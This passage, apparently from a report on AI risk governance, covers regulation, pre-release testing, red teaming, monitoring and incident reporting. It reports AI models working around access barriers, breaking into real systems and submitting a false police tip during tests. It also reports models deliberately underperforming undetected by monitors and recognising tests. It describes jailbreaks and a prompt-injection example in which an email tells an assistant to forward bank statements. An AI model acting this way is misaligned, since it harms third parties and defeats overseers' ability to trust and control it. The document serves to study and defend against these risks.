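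| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the developer, with some duties for deployers | Each system, before sale and during use | The developer, within legal requirements that regulators enforce | No access to the EU market, withdrawal, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | The developer, subject to review by the EU's AI Office | Action under the Act, with fines up to the same maximum |

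An auditor certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it sets objectives, assigns responsibilities and acts on its reviews, so the certificate does not guarantee that its AI is accurate. A company whose chatbot misstates the refund policy in one conversation out of a hundred can still earn the certificate if it has measured the fault, accepted the risk and followed its own procedures. Customers who want to know how often the chatbot is wrong need the test results.

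Under the EU Act, the same language model can fall under very different rules depending on its use. If a company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, Article 9 requires a risk-management system that considers foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The tool must also pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, although for most uses on the Act's high-risk list the developer does this assessment itself. If an airline uses the model to answer questions about tickets, the Act sets no limit on wrong answers.

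An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Code of Practice has its most extensive requirements for models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess whether such a model could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks, manipulate people harmfully, or escape human control. Loss of control is the kind of risk that NIST left out as speculative. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and should proceed only if the model meets them. But it must also send these criteria to the AI Office, which can object if they look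 too lenient.

Developers can decline to sign. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, so they have to show compliance in some other way.

A government can also take part of the decision away from the project team. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a Canadian directive under which federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people. The score puts each project on one of four levels. The lowest level requires basic documentation. The highest, which covers decisions such as parole, requires outside review and a person who can override the system. Officials facing a deadline cannot just declare such a project low-risk, though they could still give optimistic answers to the questions.

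Supervision can have a similar effect in industries where examiners already visit. OCC (2026), a US bank regulator's framework for its examiners, covers customer service as well as lending and fraud detection. Its subjects include permitted uses, suppliers, testing and internal audit, and it offers an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank that has written down its tolerance and test results will answer an examiner's questions much more easily.

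### What a false refund policy costs

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

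In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline had negligently misinformed a customer through its chatbot and ordered it to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and saw no reason why he should have known to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show that a language model was at fault.

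The award was far smaller than the cost of rebuilding a chatbot. Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how many other customers receive false answers. Suppose another airline has a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month. All the figures in this example are invented. The expected monthly loss is

$$L = N \times p \times a \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $p$ is the share that contain a false policy statement, $a$ is the share of those statements that customers act on, and $c$ is the average cost each time. The airline is considering a treatment that makes the chatbot answer only from policy text that it has retrieved.

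| Monthly figures | Present chatbot | Answers only from retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False policy statements | 1,000 (1%) | 300 (0.3%) |
| Statements that customers act on | 200 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| Loss at $150 each | $30,000 | $9,000 |
| Cost of the treatment | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $14,000 |

The treatment prevents $21,000 of losses and costs $5,000, for a net gain of $16,000 a month. The airline should apparently go ahead.

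But the result depends heavily on the assumption that customers act on 20% of false statements, which is also the hardest figure to measure. A customer who buys a ticket because of a false promise may never complain, or may assume that she misunderstood. If that share is $a$ and everything else stays the same, the treatment prevents $105,000 × $a$ of losses a month. At 20% that is $21,000, but at 3% it is only $3,150, and the treatment loses $1,850 a month. It breaks even at about 4.8%. Before deciding on the treatment, the airline could contact a sample of customers who received false answers, correct those answers, and ask what the customers did next.

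The estimate also leaves out the likely increase in "I don't know" replies from a chatbot that answers only from retrieved text. If these replies send another 2% of conversations to staff, at $6 each, the extra cost is $12,000 and the net gain falls to $4,000.

Someone must also decide whose losses count. Suppose only one customer in ten seeks compensation and the airline pays each of them in full. The treatment then cuts the airline's own bill from $3,000 to $900, and an accountant who looks only at the airline's books will reject it because the $2,100 saving is too small. Customers bear most of the loss but have no say in the decision. Counting only successful claims therefore favours leaving the fault alone, especially if the company makes claiming difficult.

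The remaining risk may still be unacceptable even if the treatment brings a net gain. With the treatment, 60 customers a month still act on false information. If the airline had set a limit of 50, it would need another measure, such as sending every question about bereavement fares to a person. It could also honour whatever the chatbot promises, which would leave the error rate unchanged but move the cost from the customer to the airline, which can fix the fault.

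### When an average cost is the wrong measure

The airline's method works tolerably well because money can repair most of the harm. Applied to sexual images of real people, it gives answers that hardly anyone would defend. If an image editor makes 10 million pictures a month, and one in 10,000 is a sexual image of someone who did not consent, it makes 1,000 such images a month. If the company values the harm at $500 per image, the monthly loss is $500,000. Under this method, the company would reject a safeguard that prevented nearly all of these images but cost $600,000 a month in computing and lost sales.

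Raising the value to $5,000 reverses the answer, but the method still fails because no evidence could show which price is right. The victims don't buy or sell images in a market, and many would not accept any sum. Averaging also hides who suffers. The loss is only five cents a picture when spread over 10 million pictures, but each victim bears all of her own harm and gets none of the benefit. Some of the damage also can't be assigned to any single picture. NIST points out that generated images of child abuse can take investigators' time away from finding real victims, even when the images resemble nobody in particular.

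A prohibition rules out this trade because the company decides in advance that no amount of revenue justifies offering the function. No filter is perfect, so some abusive images may still get through. The company investigates each one as a breach, whereas the airline expects a certain number of wrong answers each month. If the company cannot control the function, it switches it off. The EU's ban on systems that undress people without consent works in much the same way, since a developer cannot excuse missing safeguards by showing that they would cost more than the harm.

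Numbers are still useful for enforcing a prohibition. A company comparing two filters needs to know how many abusive images each one misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The company has already decided that it must prevent abusive images, and it uses these numbers to choose the best way to do so.

Prohibitions should not extend to every serious harm. A missed penicillin allergy can kill, but summaries of patient records have medical value, and neither people nor AI can produce them entirely without error. A tool that generates fake nude images of strangers has little value to weigh against its harm. Organisations therefore have to decide which risks call for prohibition before they calculate anything, and the Profile's headings do not make that distinction. Its entry for obscene, degrading or abusive content covers both child sexual abuse material and material that may be lawful,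 and no single tolerance could suit both.

### The dispute over revising the AI RMF

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the passage, which appears under a heading about free speech and American values. The White House argued that government policy should not interfere with free speech, and that AI bought by federal agencies should reflect the truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

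The first concern has some merit. Before anyone can manage misinformation, someone has to decide what is false. A company that wants federal contracts may feel obliged to follow a government agency's advice, and might suppress lawful opinions to be safe. Correcting for diversity can also make pictures less accurate, as when Google's Gemini generated images of non-white Founding Fathers.

NIST's own Profile gives the reasons for keeping these subjects. A synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread widely and caused a brief fall in the stock market, which harmed investors whatever their politics. Language models can perform less well in some languages and dialects, so people who rely on them in those languages and dialects may end up worse off than without AI. An organisation needs to know about such faults even if diversity is not one of its goals.

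Tests for bias are also useful to people on both sides of this argument. When Gao and colleagues gave language models matched résumés, many recent models favoured Black candidates. An employer who objects to racial preferences would need this kind of test to detect them in a model.

The effect of the revision therefore depends on what NIST deletes. The AI RMF's clearest reference to diversity, equity and inclusion is in Govern, where it concerns the workforce that manages AI risks. The framework separately lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. If NIST deleted only the workforce reference, organisations would still have a reason to test for discrimination. Most of the detail on misinformation and energy use is in the Profile, while the instruction names only the AI RMF. If NIST removed the tests along with the words, companies that use the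 framework as a checklist would probably stop looking for some real faults, although discrimination law would still apply to them.

In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page described version 1.0 as under revision, and in August the agency's AI resource centre still reported that a new version was in progress. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing framework. In April it published a concept note for a further profile, on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water.

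### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The name of the technology has changed faster than the framework. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in their reports and policy documents. It does not apply to the wording of statutes. The White House considers the new term a better description of what current systems can do.

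In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines "super intelligence" much more broadly, as whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so a federal report would count even a simple program that scores loan applications as "SI".

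That definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. For now, Dickey sees mainly a terminology problem for the people who run companies' AI governance programmes, because their legal definitions have not changed (*AI by any other name?*).

Agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September, but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "SI incidents" for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction, none of which requires superhuman AI. Giella found both terms on one State Department page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep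 writing "artificial intelligence".

Private companies can use either term in their risk registers. But anyone who searches federal guidance only for "AI" may now miss relevant documents, including the bank regulator's framework for customer-service chatbots.

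## Testing before release, and what a passed test cannot show

Under the AI RMF, developers choose their own tests and decide what counts as a pass. The largest developers now publish much of this work in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is one example. The company released Astra even though the model crossed a danger threshold that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

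### The steps of a release

A developer starts by writing down what the model is for and how people might misuse it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A complete list is probably impossible for Astra, which answers medical questions, writes software, browses the web and operates other programs, sometimes for users under 18. OpenAI's staff used Astra first, and it had to pass alignment tests before they could use it widely for coding. These tests check whether a model stays within the limits people have set.

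The developer next runs automated tests, which give the model prepared prompts and score its replies. Earlier models already scored close to the maximum on OpenAI's older tests, so the company built many of its prompts from real conversations that those models had handled badly. It ran these tests without the finished product's filters, because a filter could hide a fault in the model.

In red teaming, testers try to make the system produce harmful output. Many look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. OpenAI used both people and other AI models for this. Some of those models adjusted their approach over several turns as Astra replied. In the tests with fixed prompts, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Otherwise, Astra might have passed just by learning to recognise patterns in one attacker's prompts.

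The developer then compares the results with a threshold it wrote down earlier. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra met this threshold, and OpenAI's rules did not forbid its release but required stronger safeguards, even for use inside the company.

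Applying a threshold takes judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the higher threshold.

These thresholds concern dangerous abilities. For hallucinations, OpenAI reports only that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital cannot tell from this whether Astra makes few enough errors for hospital use.

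After treating a risk, the developer needs to retest each fault separately. For example, OpenAI gave Astra a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, then repeated a set of deliberately difficult office tasks. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks did not fall (4.3% before, 4.5% after). The overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, which would have hidden the lack of improvement in leaks. Developers also need to retest after each update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that the next version resisted jailbreaks less well in tests, after which the company changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

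Finally, someone has to approve the launch. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board, including a safety and security committee, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The system card then gives outsiders a record of the tests, but it can contain mistakes. On 22 September, almost three weeks after launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

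### What the Astra card measures and omits

The card covers some of the flaws that have harmed users of earlier systems much better than others.

| Flaw | Published test of Astra | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Conversations in which users had reported factual errors | The error rate in ordinary use |
| Harmful advice in long conversations | Simulated users who discuss mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance over many turns | The effect of months of daily use |
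| Help with violence or weapons | Jailbreak prompts, tried on the model without its outer filters | How often the complete product fails |
| Stereotypes | No section of its own | Whether the model treats groups differently |
| Memorized text and personal data | No section of its own | How much an attacker could extract |
| Sycophancy | No section of its own, though emotional reliance overlaps with it | How often the model endorses a user's false belief |

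A developer may have run a test even if it published no section on it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and it may have done so here, but readers cannot check a result that the company leaves out. Other developers publish some results of this kind. Anthropic, for example, summarises tests of bias for Opus 5.5.

### How much a clean result proves

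Suppose a developer runs $n$ tests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.3%. A model that fails in three uses in a thousand would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty. In 100,000 similar uses, it would fail about 300 times. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

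If one of the $n$ tests fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. A developer that discards the failure, blaming a badly written prompt, lowers its reported bound by more than a third.

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive after launch, and they almost never are. Many test prompts are variations on a few scenarios. If 1,000 prompts come from ten scenarios, and the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, the developer effectively has ten tests, and the bound is 26%. Users also bring subjects, languages and documents that are not in the test set.

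Attackers violate the assumption even more, because they search for failures and repeat the ones they find. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 230 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who succeeds can then post the working prompt on a forum. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI passes the model in some of its jailbreak tests only if it resists every attack in a series.

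Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. OpenAI chose many prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so Astra probably fails far more often on those prompts than in normal use.

Testing is also harder when the model can recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately score badly without its monitors detecting this, although mostly in experiments where testers had told it to evade them.

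Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. Two of OpenAI's tests show why. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, models met ordinary barriers, such as a message denying access, while doing office work. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hacking test alone might have suggested that Astra always respects limits.

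### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model follows them when it reads the text for someone else. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward her bank statements to a stranger. The model receives her request and the email as one sequence of tokens.

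Developers can label the parts of a model's input and train the model to put the user's instructions first. But the model learns this as a tendency and can still follow the wrong instructions. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that prompt injection attacks became a recurring problem in working products during 2025. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked them first among the risks of language models that year.

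Training has helped a lot. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the failure rate in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so the choice of attacks matters as well as the number of attempts.

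A deployer can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. If the hospital's summary tool cannot send messages, a hidden instruction in a scanned letter cannot make it email a patient's record. The instruction could still corrupt the summary, for instance by telling the model to leave out an allergy.

### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev adapted the proof from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

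*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats the safeguards as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the program can verify a proof of it. The main theorem concerns an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Such a system has infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can keep adding harmless sentences to a forbidden prompt.

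The proof uses a number $n$ and this statement about a forbidden prompt $x$: every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million, and the rest of the code has a fixed length, so for a large enough $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. If it output a prompt, it would disprove the statement that the checker had just confirmed. The checker therefore never confirms the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

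Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The possible prompts are then finite, but there are far too many to test them all.

This argument does not establish the conclusion that NIST announced. The truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, while a safeguard has to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev moves from one to the other in a single sentence. A filter that blocks every prompt cannot verify the statement about program length either, but no harmful prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, so a complete proof would need an assumption about how many harmless requests the system must answer. The conclusion is probably still right for useful systems, but the better evidence is that testers keep finding new jailbreaks. Vassilev cites 2025 experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost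 every time.

Even if the conclusion is correct, it does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works or predict how often they will succeed. It also does not make safeguards pointless. Vassilev argues that adding rules against newly discovered attacks makes the next attack harder to find. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constant red teaming, continual updates and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly, so that a new attack would require more resources than attackers have. This approach works best for hosted models, which the developer can keep updating.

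### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared published red-teaming exercises and found little agreement about the purpose, the version of the system under attack, the testers and their resources, or what the developer did with the results. They accepted that red teaming can be valuable, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theater, which reassures people without making them much safer.

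Standard terms would solve part of this problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. With shared definitions, readers could tell whether two companies had tested the same thing. But definitions cannot establish how many attempted attacks are enough for a test, or what result should stop a launch.

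Gray Swan's test of Astra addresses several of the objections, because OpenAI names the outside tester and reports the number of attacks, the number of attempts and the previous model's result. The tests of GPT-6.2 address the objection that testing is purely for show, because OpenAI changed the model's refusals after seeing the results.

The objection is still strong when applied to the decision to release Astra. OpenAI reports an 8.5% success rate for attackers but does not state what rate would have been too high. Readers learn that Astra is safer than its predecessor on this test, but not whether any result could have delayed its release.

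### Release, restrict, delay or withdraw

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 even though some test results had worsened. The model gave harmful replies to single requests slightly more often than Opus 5 had, mainly about illegal substances, and it did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the finished product's safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it also helped most often with legitimate security work. By releasing it, Anthropic accepted some residual risk in return for a more useful model. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in late 2024, two people had the final say on such decisions: the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, whose role was to represent safety.

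Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less certain gain in its ability to find them. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, so its leaders could have overruled the decision.

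Anthropic has since made restricted access a regular arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. This lets the company earn money from the general public without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities, but the safeguards also affect harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of version 5.1, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on a programming test because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. When the safeguards intervene, they pass the request to a weaker model. According to the same account, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that weaker model, so the company has to test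 it as carefully as the main one.

Delay costs a developer more, because it earns nothing from the new model while it waits. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei himself overruled the commercial argument for release, but he could also reverse the decision, and Anthropic will judge when the filters are good enough. An outside auditor with a published target would make the pause harder to abandon if a competitor pulled ahead.

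A developer can choose to withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it does not comply. The Commission does not depend on sales of the model, so it is a more independent check than the company's executives. But it does not approve these models before launch, so it will usually act only after the model is in use and someone has reported a problem.

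## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Once a system is in use, its developer and deployer learn of faults mainly from logs and complaints. A report of one bad output leads to a change in the system only if people follow it through several more steps, and it can get lost at any of them.

### From a bad output to a changed system

If a pharmacist complains that the hospital's summary tool left out a patient's penicillin reaction, the tool's log should already contain the source record, the request, the summary, the time and the model version. Most readers will not spot such an omission, so the hospital also needs to regularly check a sample of summaries that nobody has complained about.

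The next step is triage, or deciding how urgent the problem is. If the patient is about to receive antibiotics, someone needs to phone the ward within minutes, and the person on duty may have to switch the tool off. Minor errors, such as a misspelled street name, can wait.

Investigators then look for the cause. Running the record through the tool again may not reproduce the error, because the output varies. If the model omits the allergy in one run out of 200, there is a 95% chance that ten new runs will all include it. Investigators should therefore check the log. If the search software never retrieved page 31, the hospital should repair the search. If the model received the page and still omitted the allergy, the hospital needs another check or a different model.

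Correcting the one summary protects only that patient, so the hospital also has to change the tool, repeat its tests and search older summaries for the same fault. It should notify the affected patients, their doctors and the supplier, whose other customers may have the same problem.

Finally, the hospital updates its risk assessment. Its limit was one allergy error a year that doctors miss. If such errors really occurred at that rate, independently of each other, the chance of three or more in three months would be

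$$1 - e^{-0.25}\left(1 + 0.25 + \frac{0.25^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.002.$$

Three missed errors in the first quarter would therefore be strong evidence that the real rate is above the limit, and the hospital should stop using the tool until it finds out why.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

Few organisations have a settled way of monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties practitioners face in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (AI 800-4). NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. (The report gives the total attendance as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The report divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the hospital's tool.

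| Category | Question | What the hospital might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Allergy statements that contradict the record |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Delays and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | How often doctors open the source page |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | Hidden instructions in scanned letters |
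| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Records that staff paste into personal chatbot accounts |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of patients get worse care |

The most basic gap is that organisations have no trusted standards for what to measure or how. Participants also wanted guidance on what to do when a measurement looks wrong. Many lacked correct answers to compare the output with. Participants mentioned human factors relatively often, while the papers concentrated more on security. Rao and colleagues take this difference as a possible sign that researchers have neglected how people use these systems.

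The survey is a good list of problems, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each one is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in systems that act on their own.

### Privacy, missing logs and split responsibility

Hospitals are often not allowed to share the log that explains a fault. It contains a patient's record, and Rao and colleagues cite work warning that the law may forbid passing on personal data in logs without consent. Promises of confidentiality to business customers can also prevent sharing. Some developers therefore study only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. This protects users better but loses detail. For example, a summary might show that complaints about medication have doubled without showing which drug the model left out.

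Logs can also be scattered or missing. The hospital's database, the search software and the hosted model may keep separate records, and investigators can't match them without a shared reference number. If a doctor used a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no log. User feedback fills few of these gaps because, as one workshop participant pointed out, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Surveys are therefore especially poor at detecting sycophancy.

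Responsibility is also divided between the hospital and the developer. A hospital that knows what happened on the ward cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the developer, who can change it, usually doesn't know what happened. Each can reasonably expect the other to investigate, and participants asked who was responsible for correcting a problem once it had been found. With open weights, there may be no central organisation to monitor how people use the model.

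A year later these questions were still open. On 14 May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing incidents, and NIST published the findings in November as IR 8621. Its areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying who does what among developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues revised in 2025, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

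*AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides from the workshop, describes two planned lines of work, one on attacks on AI systems and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction. The second focuses on harm "particularly to national security and public safety", so it may be of little help to an airline whose chatbot gives customers false refund rules.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer can now connect a language model to tools, such as a web browser, and train it to act by writing commands that other software carries out. The model reads a page, writes a command to fill in a box or press a button, and receives the result as more text. A person who reads a false summary may doubt it before acting on it, but a model with tools may send a false statement to someone else before anyone has reviewed it.

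On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of a suspect.

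Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The company therefore left the model to judge whether a false witness statement was destructive, and the owners of the websites had not agreed to take part in a test.

Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*) and published a report two days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The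 police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair account of what happened, but it was spam filtering, in which Anthropic had no part, that kept the tip from detectives. If the tip had reached them, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

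Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This stops the fault in those tests immediately but does not help customers who let Claude use the web, so Anthropic is also changing the model's training. It attributes most of the cases in its report to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip does not fit that explanation well, since no restriction blocked the model, so training against persistence may not be enough to prevent another such tip.

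Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip, even though Anthropic had unusually favourable conditions. It was both developer and deployer, it ran the test itself, it had the logs, and no customer's privacy was involved. An outside company using the same model would probably have found the tip later or not at all. The police could not have helped much, because a false tip from a model looks like a false tip from a person. One case cannot show how long detection usually takes, but this one shows that logs are of little use unless someone searches them for the right thing.

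Searching transcripts is difficult at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it came across a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found no further cases as severe, and Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip.

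US agencies have since published advice that addresses several of these weaknesses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include limiting an agent to approved sites where possible, stating clearly what it may not do, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. A list of approved sites would have prevented the tip, but would also have defeated the purpose of a test on random web pages. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages instead.

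### Which incidents developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

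The California law covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

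A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York legislators amended their law to follow California's closely.

The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Those that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice commit to filing a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Similar duties for high-risk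 systems will have practical effect only from December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

The table compares these definitions with the kinds of harm that generative AI has caused or could cause. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts, which courts have not yet tested.

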